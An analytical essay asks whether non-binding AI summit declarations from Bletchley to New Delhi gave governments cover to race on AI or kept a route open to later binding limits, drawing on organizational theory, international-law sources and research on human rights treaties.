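# Did AI summit declarations normalize national AI competition?

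## What the AI summits are and what a declaration commits a state to

The AI summits are a series of meetings where governments discuss artificial intelligence with each other, AI companies and researchers. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Each summit has produced a declaration that governments endorse but that does not legally bind them.

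At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not (*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, UK government, 2023). Fifteen months later, at the Paris summit, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion AI initiative and said that "global leadership is still up for grabs", as Stieffatre reported in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. India had also endorsed the Bletchley warning, and at the 2026 New Delhi summit its electronics minister forecast over $200 billion of AI and deep-tech investment within two years, according to Nolan (2026) in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

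These positions need not contradict each other. A government can think a technology is dangerous and still want to be good at it, or think that whoever leads will write the safety rules. But the same governments took both positions at the same series of summits. Did endorsing the warnings make it easier or harder for them to compete openly, or did it make no difference?

### The four summits

| Summit | Host | Official name | Main text | Endorsers |
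|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; press count of 61 countries within days |
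| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | AI Impact Summit Declaration | 88 countries and organizations at first, 91 by 24 February |

Signatory counts vary between sources because the lists stay open. The final Paris text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, without the United States or Britain. The French presidency told reporters that more might join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), and TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) put the number at 61 three days after the meeting. India's total also rose when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined late, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

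Seoul, by contrast, has two counts because leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a Ministerial Statement (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). A count of 27 signatories for "Seoul" therefore refers to the ministers' text.

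### How governments make a declaration

The host government runs the drafting, officials from other governments comment, and the states that find the text acceptable endorse it. Some governments are more closely involved in the drafting than others. For example, Australia belonged to the steering committee and the working groups behind the Paris outcomes, according to its Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

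EU documents show how its member states approved the Paris summit statement. The Council of the European Union, in which the member governments sit, authorized the European Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate. National delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent written comments, and the Commission delivered a final version on 4 February, according to the Council's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The next day, the Council's secretariat asked member states whether the Commission could endorse the text on their behalf. They were to answer "YES or NO" by email by noon the following day, according to the Council's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). After two extensions, the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, four days before the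 summit opened. The Council's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all member states voted in favour. Italy added a reservation that it would decide later whether to join one of the initiatives in the text, a platform for "public interest AI", because the initiative had too few details.

One sentence changed even after that vote. In the draft of 7 February, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final text, they only take note of discussions in other international forums. A footnote to the draft limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This leaves out all military AI, a large exclusion for anyone interested in rivalry between states.

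The New Delhi summit followed the same pattern. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, matches the published declaration almost word for word, except that the number of countries is blank and the endorsers are listed as "A", "B" and "C". By then, most governments mainly had to decide whether to endorse it. Henna Virkkunen, a European Commission vice-president, was responsible for endorsing it in India on the EU's behalf, according to the Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). No parliament then ratifies the text, and no inspector or court checks whether states comply with it.

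### What the endorsement is worth in law

EU officials classify the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument". A Council document in the Austrian parliament's files uses the same term for the New Delhi declaration in its title (Austrian Parliament, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026).

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies international law, is still drafting guidance on what that category means. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), a June 2026 statement by the chair of the commission's drafting committee, describes the provisional text. Under that text, a non-legally binding agreement is a written agreement between states or international organizations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Whether an agreement qualifies depends on what the participants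 intended, whatever the document is called. If they wrote into the text that it does not bind them, that is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. If they wrote nothing, lawyers weigh several elements together, including the circumstances of adoption and the participants' later conduct.

On that test, none of the four declarations looks like a treaty. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) is the clearest on this point, using the word "voluntary" ten times in the copy posted by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The Bletchley text has no such disclaimer, so its status has to be inferred from its wording. Governments there "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve", and they qualify the promises closest to policy with "as appropriate" or "national circumstances".

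The words "as such" in the commission's definition allow for a non-binding agreement to have limited legal effects. According to Fife, some members pointed out that such an agreement can count as later practice when lawyers interpret an existing treaty, and it may also have effects in a country's domestic law. So a declaration can matter legally, but it cannot give one state a claim against another for building a larger model.

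A treaty differs from a declaration at nearly every step. States sign it, usually ratify it through their own constitutional procedures, and owe each other performance once it enters into force. The closest example in this field is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The European Parliament approved the EU's signature of the convention, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Britain signed it in 2024 but had not ratified it by June 2026. Ministers can avoid much of this process by choosing a non-binding instrument instead. In a House of Lords debate in Westminster Brief's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, one speaker complained that parliamentary scrutiny depends on an agreement's form rather than its substance, and that the government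 often chooses the form. The Foreign Office keeps no central list of Britain's non-binding instruments, as the minister Malhotra (2026) confirmed in *Treaties*.

The political commitment made at Bletchley was narrow. A week after the summit, the British government told Parliament that the declaration "committed countries to further collaborate" on a shared scientific understanding of the risks (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the host's own account, records that several participants said voluntary commitments would need a legal footing "in due course". It also records a suggestion that developers might have to prove some models safe before deploying them. Neither idea is in the declaration, so endorsing the declaration did not mean endorsing them.

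Governments act as though these texts have consequences. Italy entered a reservation about a single platform. Britain stayed out of the Paris statement, and the minister Twycross (2025) later explained in a letter that it had wanted more "practical clarity" on global governance.

### Frontier AI, national competition and normalization

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The governments at Bletchley also included specialized systems with dangerous capabilities. Under both definitions, what counts as frontier AI changes as models improve. The models that worried ministers in 2023 have long since fallen behind the frontier, and the declaration sets no fixed level of capability at which anyone must act.

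National AI competition, or racing, is state policy that aims to develop advanced AI faster than rivals or to hold a lead over them. Sarah Edwards, chairing a British parliamentary hearing in April 2026, called the frontier race "the global competition to build and control the most advanced AI systems" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Spending on AI is not necessarily racing. A country that builds data centres to run its hospitals, or to avoid being cut off by a foreign supplier, has a goal that other countries can also achieve. Von der Leyen's remark about global leadership is different, because only one party can lead. Governments mix the two aims, often in one speech, so some cases will be borderline.

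Normalization is the process by which governments and the public come to accept open racing as ordinary state conduct. It concerns how acceptable racing is, which is separate from how much of it goes on. Most large states spy, for example, but most still refuse to admit to particular operations, so espionage is common without being fully accepted. The claim that summit declarations normalized AI competition means that governments once had to justify racing and no longer do, and that the declarations helped cause this change. Three tests can be used to check this claim.

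1. **The texts treat national advantage as a legitimate aim.** Praise for innovation or investment does not meet this test, because every country can gain from those at once. The governments would have to approve, in the text, of a state's getting ahead or staying ahead. If they write only about shared benefits, the test fails, however commercial the summit around it was.

2. **Governments cite summit participation to deflect demands for limits.** Here the record has to contain a demand for a limit and a reply that offers the summits in its place. A House of Lords exchange of 23 June 2026, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes close. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, opened with a list of Britain's international work on AI, including "the AI summit series". Lord Clement-Jones then asked when Britain would ratify the Council of Europe convention and whether it would champion binding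 obligations. She gave no date and did not take up the second question. Yet her reply to him was about the convention's flexibility and did not mention the summits, so the exchange falls short of a clear pass.

3. **Openly racing becomes less costly to a government's reputation.** The cost could take the form of criticism from allies, trouble at home or a loss of standing in negotiations. This is the hardest test to apply, because it needs a baseline. If a government could already announce in 2023 that it meant to win at AI and pay nothing for it, the declarations had no cost to lower.

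Some of the tests carry more weight than others. A pass on the first would show what governments were willing to write down, which may only reflect what they already thought. The third could be met for reasons unrelated to any summit, such as a US election or a sudden advance in AI capabilities. The second ties the summits most directly to the racing, because a pass would show a government using a summit to protect it.

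There are three views on what this evidence will show. The first is that the declarations let states look cooperative while they raced. The second is that the declarations kept later limits possible by giving governments shared terms and a habit of meeting, which a binding agreement could build on. The third is that they changed little, because states would have competed or held back about as much without them.

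## The view that declarations gave states cover to race

On this view, the declarations made racing easier because they satisfied people who wanted restraint. Ministers could show worried voters a summit and an agreed text while national spending on AI went ahead. Critics of Cold War arms control similarly argued that it managed the arms race without ending it. The view can be right even if nobody lied. Its best support comes from research on how schools, hospitals and town councils cope with more demands than they can meet.

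### Decoupling and organized hypocrisy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many offices, plans and procedures that do little for their work because outsiders expect them. An organization without them looks illegitimate and loses support, however efficient it is. But these structures often get in the way of the work, so organizations keep them on paper and let staff work around them. Adopting a formal commitment while leaving practice unchanged is called decoupling.

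Managers do this by choosing vague goals, or goals they can meet just by carrying out a procedure. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Managers also avoid collecting data on results, neglect implementation and turn inspection into a ceremony. This reduces disputes and wins support from a wider range of outsiders. Most of the people involved act in good faith.

Brunsson (1986) went further in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, treating talk, decisions and products as three separate things that an organization supplies to the outside world. An organization facing conflicting demands can meet one with talk, another with a decision and a third with what it does. He later developed the argument in a book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy*.

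His example is a Swedish city whose voters wanted several large investments when the city could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians put a new school at the top of a list of 44 projects and campaigned on it. A few weeks after the election, the same politicians ranked the school next to last. The budget a month later left out the school and included four other projects. The city built one of them, a new town hall.

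Brunsson concluded that action in one direction is "facilitated by a compensating ideology in another direction". He also pointed out that a liberal government that came to power after 44 years of socialist rule carried out the most extensive nationalization of Swedish industry. He suggested, with a "maybe", that a government known for opposing a policy can carry it out more easily because its critics are off guard.

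The declarations gave governments cover only if racing would have been harder without them, as Brunsson's idea of compensation implies. If the declarations were instead decoupled from policy, governments endorsed them and then did what they would have done anyway.

In *Sovereignty*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner uses "organized hypocrisy" in another sense, to mean "the presence of longstanding norms that are frequently violated". Rulers affirm that states should stay out of each other's domestic affairs, then interfere when it suits them. A later chapter, *The durability of organized hypocrisy* (2011), argues that this lasts because the actors who matter have had no incentive to bring principle and behaviour closer together. Krasner holds that national power and interests explain states' behaviour better than norms do. His version therefore gives more support to the view that the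 declarations changed little. It also fits the AI summits less well than Brunsson's, because there was no longstanding norm against AI racing in 2023.

### Ritual cooperation

States can keep up appearances together as well as separately. In Allegra Lab's *Charlesworth and Larking discuss their new book* (2015), the legal scholars Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking describe the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments examine each other's human rights records. The review covers all 193 UN members, and none had refused to take part at the time of the interview. Charlesworth and Larking suggest that some take part in a spirit of "ritualism", which their colleagues John and Valerie Braithwaite define as accepting the procedure "while losing all focus on achieving the goals or outcomes themselves". Such a government files its report and attends its hearing but doesn't care whether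 anyone's rights improve.

Charlesworth and Larking do not equate ritualism with failure. A state that regularly has to account for itself in public may change its behaviour, whatever it first intended. Under the review, each state receives recommendations, replies to them, and reports at its next review on those it accepted. The AI summit declarations set up no similar process, so no government has to tell the next summit how it acted on the last declaration.

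Jones and Smith (2007), in *Making Process, Not Progress*, judged the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) more harshly. From three cases of its economic and security work, they concluded that its norms and practices could sustain only limited, bureaucratic contact between governments, and they saw no integrated community emerging. The AI summits raise the same suspicion, since one of their most consistent results has been another summit. But governments had held only four by early 2026, a small number for judging whether the process is making progress.

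### How the mechanism would work for AI

The argument about AI has four steps. The first is that warnings from prominent AI researchers put governments under pressure to respond. In spring 2023 these researchers signed two open letters. One asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and the other ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

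Governments then held a summit at Bletchley Park, where they acknowledged a possible catastrophe and agreed to study it together. Brunsson observed that organizations under conflicting demands are drawn to problems without solutions, since nobody can insist that they solve them and the discussion can go on indefinitely. A shared scientific inquiry into a poorly understood danger has some of the same appeal, though it may also be what a sincere government would do first.

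In the third step, pressure for legislation falls. A legislator who might have introduced a bill after Bletchley could reasonably decide to wait for Seoul, and then for Paris. The argument depends most on this step, which has the least evidence behind it. To confirm it, someone would have to find legislators, officials or campaigners who pressed less for legislation because a summit was under way.

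Last, the spending continues, much as governments have expanded fossil-fuel production while making climate pledges. No one has to plan this. Brunsson stressed that an organization can be inconsistent even if none of its members is, because different departments handle the talk and the action. A technology ministry may negotiate the declaration while a finance ministry pays for the computing. At the Paris summit, the European Commission both endorsed the statement and announced its own investment plan.

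Brunsson's three outputs fit the summits fairly well. The declarations are talk, and the data centres and national research programmes are products. Ministers at Seoul came closer to a decision when they agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. If the view is right, the thresholds should start as a priority and later be dropped, like the Swedish school that was high on the list at first and then left out of the budget.

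### What critics of the summits have said

Days before the Paris summit, the news site Transformer published a 30 January draft of the statement, with reactions (*Leaked*). Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, said it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The draft omitted the thresholds promised at Seoul. An anonymous governance expert thought it "inexcusably derelict" of governments not to declare at least an intention to prepare for artificial general intelligence.

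These critics supply part of the case by describing a text that places no obligations on its endorsers and an earlier promise that its drafters dropped. None of them argued that the summits helped governments race. Miotti came closest when he contrasted the statement's omission of superintelligence with company executives "rushing towards building" it, but he was referring to a race among companies. He also praised the "historic progress" made at Bletchley and Seoul and complained that Paris had broken it off, so he probably did not regard the whole series as cover.

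Nick Moës of The Future Society, another governance group, was more favourable. He wanted stronger international work on systemic risks but called a planned observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward".

Paris fits this view poorly in some ways. Talk can compensate for action only when the two conflict, and the Paris organizers said little that conflicted with what states were doing. According to Transformer, the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". A government that says this has no gap between its words and actions to hide. People who hold the cover view can answer that Bletchley had already given states the cover they needed. But that answer counts both strong and weak warnings as evidence of cover.

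### Evidence from human rights treaties

The best statistical evidence for something like cover comes from research on human rights treaties. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui 2005) studies whether governments that ratify these treaties treat their citizens better. Its starting point is that the share of states reported as repressive had grown even as the average state ratified more and more of the available treaties. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six core UN treaties by 1992, but abuses there reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995.

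Their data covered 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They graded each state in each year on a five-level scale for political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using annual reports by the US State Department and, secondarily, Amnesty International. They counted how many of the six core treaties the state had ratified and, as a measure of its links to international civil society, how many international non-governmental organizations (NGOs) its citizens belonged to. They then estimated how each factor related to repression using an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes, which controlled for national income, trade, democracy, population and the state's past record.

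States that had ratified more treaties treated their citizens worse, other things being equal. Each additional treaty was associated with a statistically significant drop of 0.069 on the model's underlying scale of respect for rights, and each additional NGO link with a rise of 0.0003. The average state had about 495 such links, and by these estimates 200 to 300 more would offset one ratification. The association with NGO links was positive in every version of the model.

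Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments risk little by ratifying, because the treaties have no enforcement, and they gain legitimacy. That legitimacy can protect them, since other states find it harder to press a government that has already signed. Meanwhile, activists hold governments to the standards that the treaties made respectable.

The harmful effect is the less certain half of the finding. After controlling for differences between years, the treaty estimate fell by half, to 0.034, and was no longer statistically significant. Ratification and reported repression were both rising over the period, so part of the link may only reflect that common trend. The paper also acknowledges that it cannot establish whether ratification encouraged repression or whether repression was already getting worse for other reasons. It tested one rival explanation,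 that monitors write more about countries that have just signed a treaty. In a random sample of 15 states, reports on torture did not become systematically longer or more detailed after states ratified the convention against torture.

Both sides of the argument about AI summits can use this study. Those who think the declarations gave states cover can cite its finding that governments used treaties as a shield. If binding treaties with monitoring committees did not reliably restrain governments, a voluntary text with no committee is even less likely to. The study's findings on NGOs help those who think the declarations left a way to hold states to their word, because they read them as evidence that outsiders can successfully enforce even an empty promise.

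A declaration earns a government less credit than a treaty does, so it should also provide less cover. The evidence that campaigners can use treaties as leverage is indirect, because the study's civil-society measure counts international NGOs of every kind and the study did not directly observe activists using treaties this way. Its hypothesis was also that the pressure would reach countries whether or not they had ratified a treaty. The study therefore gives campaigners a reason to want an international standard on AI, but a weaker reason to care whether their own government endorses it. Human rights groups also had decades to build their networks and could publicize the cases of individual prisoners, while campaigners on frontier AI are mostly warning about harms that have not happened yet.

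### Does the gap show that the words mattered?

The main objection to this view is that a gap between words and deeds does not show that the words caused the deeds. Governments have strong reasons to race even without a declaration, because they want growth and military strength and fear falling behind. A state that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and then built data centres might have built them without the summit. The Swedish story has the same weakness, since the politicians who promised a school and built a town hall might have built the town hall anyway.

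This question is harder to settle for AI summits than for human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had more than 2,000 observations, each of one state in one year, and still could not tell cause from coincidence. The AI summits offer very little to compare, because there have been only four, few states can compete at the frontier, and most of those states endorsed most of the texts.

People who hold the cover view can meet the objection by granting that rivalry caused the racing and claiming only that the declarations made it easier, by weakening demands for restraint. The gap then proves little, and the relevant evidence is what happened to those demands. The strongest evidence would be a government citing the summits as a reason to delay a binding limit. The House of Lords exchange of June 2026 fell short of that.

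The American record also counts against this view. If endorsing a vague text gave states useful cover, the United States had good reason to endorse the Paris statement, but it refused. A year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Perhaps American officials saw some value in appearing cooperative by then. But the United States had been able to keep developing AI without endorsing the 2025 statement, so it did not badly need the cover.

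*Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020), a study of how companies talk about social responsibility, also argues that Brunsson focuses too much on the present. Brunsson expects talk to relieve the pressure to act, but the study argues that talk can also lead to action later, because organizations often have to talk about a goal before they know how to pursue it. A promise that looks hypocritical in its first year may look like a first step a decade later. The AI summits began only in 2023, so it is early to judge them.

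### What the view predicts

If the declarations gave cover, their texts should be vague and many governments should endorse them, including the ones racing hardest. In Meyer and Rowan's account, a commitment that nobody can measure can attract supporters who want different things. The New Delhi declaration fits this pattern, since Daily Sabah reported that both the United States and China endorsed it. But this does little to distinguish the cover view from its rivals. Diplomats who hope to build towards a treaty also start with modest language and a long list of participants, and a declaration that changes nothing is easy for everyone to endorse.

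If the declarations gave states cover to race, there should also be little follow-up. Governments would quietly let promises with deadlines lapse, and any reviews they held would be too mild to embarrass anyone. The Seoul promise on thresholds is a good test, because ministers said what they would produce and roughly when. If it lapsed, that would count against the idea that the summits were leading towards limits, but it would not show that they gave states cover, since governments also forget promises that never mattered.

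Brunsson's theory makes the more distinctive prediction that the governments racing hardest should be the most eager to endorse warnings, and that their warnings should grow stronger as their spending rises. If the warnings fade while spending grows, talk is no longer compensating for action, and defenders of the view have to show that the earlier warnings had already made it easier for governments to race.

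If the declarations gave states cover to race, ministers facing a bill, a moratorium or a proposed treaty would regularly reply that the summit process is already dealing with the problem, and some of the people asking for limits would accept that answer. This is the view's most telling prediction, because neither rival view gives much reason to expect it. If ministers instead reject limits by talking about growth, jobs or China and seldom mention the summits, the most important evidence for the view is missing.

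## The view that declarations kept a route open to later limits

On this view, the declarations preserved shared terms and a habit of meeting for a time when governments might be readier to accept limits. Its supporters can grant that some ministers endorsed the Bletchley Declaration only to look responsible, because its words are still on the public record for others to use.

### How governments get caught by their own words

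The European Union's eastward enlargement shows how this can happen. In *The Community Trap*, Schimmelfennig (2001) asked why the EU opened membership talks with five former communist countries in 1998 when most of its members had reasons not to. In the early 1990s, only three of the twelve members (Britain, Denmark and Germany) wanted an early and firm commitment. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose farm and regional subsidies, and France had reason to fear that the newcomers would side with Germany. The applicants had little bargaining power. Most did 40 to 65 per cent of their trade with the EU, while the whole region accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of EU members' external trade.

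But after 1989 the new governments in eastern Europe quoted the members' own speeches back to them. The Community's founding treaty gave "any European state" the right to apply, and for three decades western leaders had talked of uniting the whole continent. This talk required little of them while the Soviet Union kept eastern Europe out of reach. Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, also mocked members who made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

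Supporters of enlargement then offered the reluctant governments a series of small, mostly symbolic steps that were awkward to refuse. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that backed their hopes of joining, and Hungary's prime minister promptly declared his confidence in "the French President's word". The Commission exceeded its instructions by adding a line about membership to the draft association agreements, and no member state formally objected. Each step made the next harder to refuse. Eight of the former communist countries joined in 2004.

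Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. A government comes under pressure to act on words it has publicly endorsed, because abandoning them would damage its reputation. The reluctant members stopped openly opposing enlargement, though they had not changed their minds about it. Entrapment requires that a government has publicly endorsed a standard, that the standard is too clear to reinterpret easily, that the government cares what the other members think of it, and that somebody confronts it with the contradiction. Schimmelfennig concedes that he has no direct evidence that worries about reputation decided the matter. Much of his evidence is that governments did not raise objections they could have raised.

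The tactic is still in use. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, published by Leiden Security and Global Affairs, describes how President Zelenskyy appealed to the EU's own values in support of Ukraine's application, which his government submitted five days after the Russian invasion began.

Public language can also constrain speakers before anyone uses it against them. *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (Elster, 2000) compares the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 with the French constituent assembly of 1789–1791. Delegates with selfish aims often argued from principle, since a neutral listener has no reason to care about someone else's interests. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". A delegate who has defended a claim on principle may have to accept the same principle when it works against them.

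This effect depends on an audience. In *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, Damele applies Elster's ideas to the drafting of Italy's constitution in 1946–47, and explains that closed sessions push delegates towards bargaining, while public ones make it harder to retreat from a stated principle. At the AI summits, officials draft the declarations in private and ministers endorse them in public, so the pressure to sound principled should affect the speeches more than the text of the declarations.

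The Italian debates also show why clear standards are hard to get. Christian Democrats wanted the constitution to declare marriage indissoluble, and the left-wing parties opposed them. The two sides compromised by calling the family a "natural society", a phrase that each could interpret in its own way. Rivals who negotiate over AI have the same incentive to choose vague words, which make it hard to hold them to what they signed.

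### From tactical concessions to compliance

The spiral model, which Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink published in 1999, describes how a repressive government can come to respect human rights in stages. At first the government denies that outsiders have any right to criticize it. When campaigners at home and abroad keep up the pressure, it makes tactical concessions that it hopes will quiet them. These concessions give its domestic critics more room to act, and the government starts to argue about whether it is breaking the rules, which partly concedes that they apply. Later it accepts the rules in its laws and treaties, and if the pressure continues, it eventually obeys them in practice.

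An AI declaration looks like a tactical concession. If the model applies, insincerity at this stage is normal, and we can infer little from it about where the process will end. Supporters of the cover view take the same insincerity as evidence for their case, so the two sides can agree about a minister's motives in 2023 and still disagree about the declaration's effects.

Later research is less encouraging. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, list conditions that make a government more likely to keep its human rights commitments. Shaming works only if the government, or an audience that matters to it, believes in the norm. Rich and heavily armed states can resist pressure that would move small ones. In the original case studies, Morocco was the only authoritarian state that improved without a change of regime.

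Another of their conditions fits AI closely. Compliance is harder when one body makes a promise and another has to keep it, as when a state signs a text and private firms must change what they do. Governments endorse the AI declarations, but companies build most frontier models. This is less of a problem for AI than in areas such as labour standards along a long supply chain, because only a few companies are at the frontier.

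Great powers are the hardest test for the model. In *The Persistent Power of Human Rights*, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink (2013) discuss the Bush administration's challenge to the norm against torture and China's continuing resistance to human rights pressure. Risse and Börzel add that after the September 2001 attacks, the US government managed for a time to build a public case against applying the torture ban universally. The United States and China are also the two states whose restraint would matter most for frontier AI.

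### Soft law as a first step

Non-binding rules and commitments, or soft law, can also become binding without anyone being shamed. In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed three measures of how "hard" an international agreement is: whether it binds the parties, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party authority to interpret and apply it. The AI declarations are soft on all three, but governments can harden an agreement on one measure at a time.

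*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, as summarized on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, includes an example of non-binding standards that led to a binding treaty. The UN's food and environment agencies issued the standards, on trade in pesticides and other dangerous chemicals, in 1985 and 1987, and the convention followed in 1998. In between, governments used a voluntary procedure that let importing countries refuse listed chemicals, so they already had a working rule to put in the treaty when they negotiated it.

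Governments can agree on soft law faster than on binding rules, give up less control and revise it as they learn, which suits a technology they barely understand. But these advantages are also reasons to keep it non-binding. Abbott and Snidal thought states sometimes use soft law as a step towards binding rules and often prefer it for its own sake, so a government's choice of a non-binding text is weak evidence of whether it wants binding rules later.

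Declarations can lead to later limits only if governments have a forum where they revisit the text and make it more precise, and if the text contains terms specific enough to turn into legal rules. A promise to cooperate is too vague for that. The risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul would have been a step forward because they would have made the commitments more precise while leaving them voluntary.

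### What the AI summits can supply

At Bletchley, governments agreed to language that critics could later cite. Besides acknowledging possible catastrophe, they affirmed that understanding the risks and how to address them was "especially urgent", and said that developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. An opposition politician could read either line to a minister and ask what the government had done about it.

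The minister could reply that the same document's endorsers also recognized the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and agreed to act "as appropriate". Reluctant EU members used a similar defence when they argued that enlargement might get in the way of deeper integration, another European ideal. This argument was weak against Germany and the Commission, which plainly wanted both enlargement and deeper integration. Advocates of AI limits would need similar support from a government that has its own AI industry and that nobody could accuse of trying to slow down its competitors.

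Four summits took place in under two and a half years. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, treats it as undisputed that Bletchley began "an iterative process of consensus-building". However, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) points out that hosts have typically decided who takes part, and that each meeting's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. A new host can therefore let an unfinished promise lapse without any government having to vote against it.

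*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) defends the summit series more firmly. It proposes institutions modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It credits the summits with "high-level and productive participation from China" and calls them a "natural venue" for governments to agree on risk thresholds and on how to respond when a model crosses one. It also describes two tracks, a large one that includes China and a smaller one for US allies. The allies could then try stricter commitments without waiting for China, which would still be in the wider talks.

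The same work records that Anne Bouverot, who led the Paris summit, had called for it to launch a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. This seems at odds with her reported dismissal of catastrophic risks as "science fiction", though a government can want binding standards for other reasons. The Paris statement created no such organization, and the governments did not make the move to hard law that she had proposed.

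The summits also produced an international scientific report on AI safety and contacts between the government institutes that test models. On the view that the declarations kept a route open to later limits, both matter more than the declarations' wording. A regular report gives critics evidence that governments themselves commissioned. Risse and Börzel found that the original spiral model left out governments that break their promises because they are unable, rather than unwilling, to keep them. Shared testing methods address this gap, since a state must be able to test a frontier model to enforce a limit on it.

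China and the United States have both endorsed the same text twice, at Bletchley and New Delhi. In between, China did not endorse the Seoul Declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, and the United States declined to endorse the Paris statement. Neither left the process permanently, which has some value between rivals. But this is weak evidence for entrapment, because the governments Schimmelfennig studied belonged to a community whose approval they wanted, and Washington and Beijing do not depend on each other's approval. The declarations seem more likely to embarrass Britain, Canada or the EU, whose ministers answer to voters and allies who might care.

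The summits most clearly lack an actor in the Commission's position. The Commission could propose a sentence to reluctant governments, which then had to object or stay quiet. Campaigners can quote a declaration, but they cannot propose a draft at the next summit.

### How long to wait for "later"

The view that declarations kept a route open to later limits is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the limits are still to come, and they can point to slow precedents. European leaders spoke of a united continent for about thirty years before anyone could hold them to it, and the chemicals standards took more than a decade to become a treaty. Supporters also cite the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which dissidents in the Soviet bloc used against their own governments. If the AI summits are given as long as the chemicals standards were, nobody can judge them before 2036. Companies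 may build a dangerous frontier AI system before then, and the route will have failed if limits meant to prevent this arrive only afterwards.

One test of this view is whether the declarations could still lead to limits. Once countries began pressing to join the EU, its commitment to them grew more specific every few years. It grudgingly acknowledged their hopes in the association agreements, agreed in principle to admit them at Copenhagen, and decided on practical preparations at Essen. The AI declarations need not have become a treaty by now, but they should be moving toward one, or at least not weakening.

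If the United States or China stopped attending the summits, that would be strong evidence against this view, because talks on later limits would have to begin in another forum. A single refusal to sign, like the American one in Paris, is weaker evidence because it may only reflect disagreement with one text.

The view would also be weaker if later declarations dropped the warnings. A critic could still quote the Bletchley text, but a minister could fairly reply that governments have since agreed on something different. The view would be weaker still if the newer declarations gave critics nothing to use in place of the old warnings.

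New initiatives might also ignore the summits. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces both to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. Both therefore began outside the summits, although their members may still borrow ideas from them. If people who draft limits on frontier AI never cite a summit text or use the scientific report or the testing network, it will be hard to argue that the summits helped bring about those limits.

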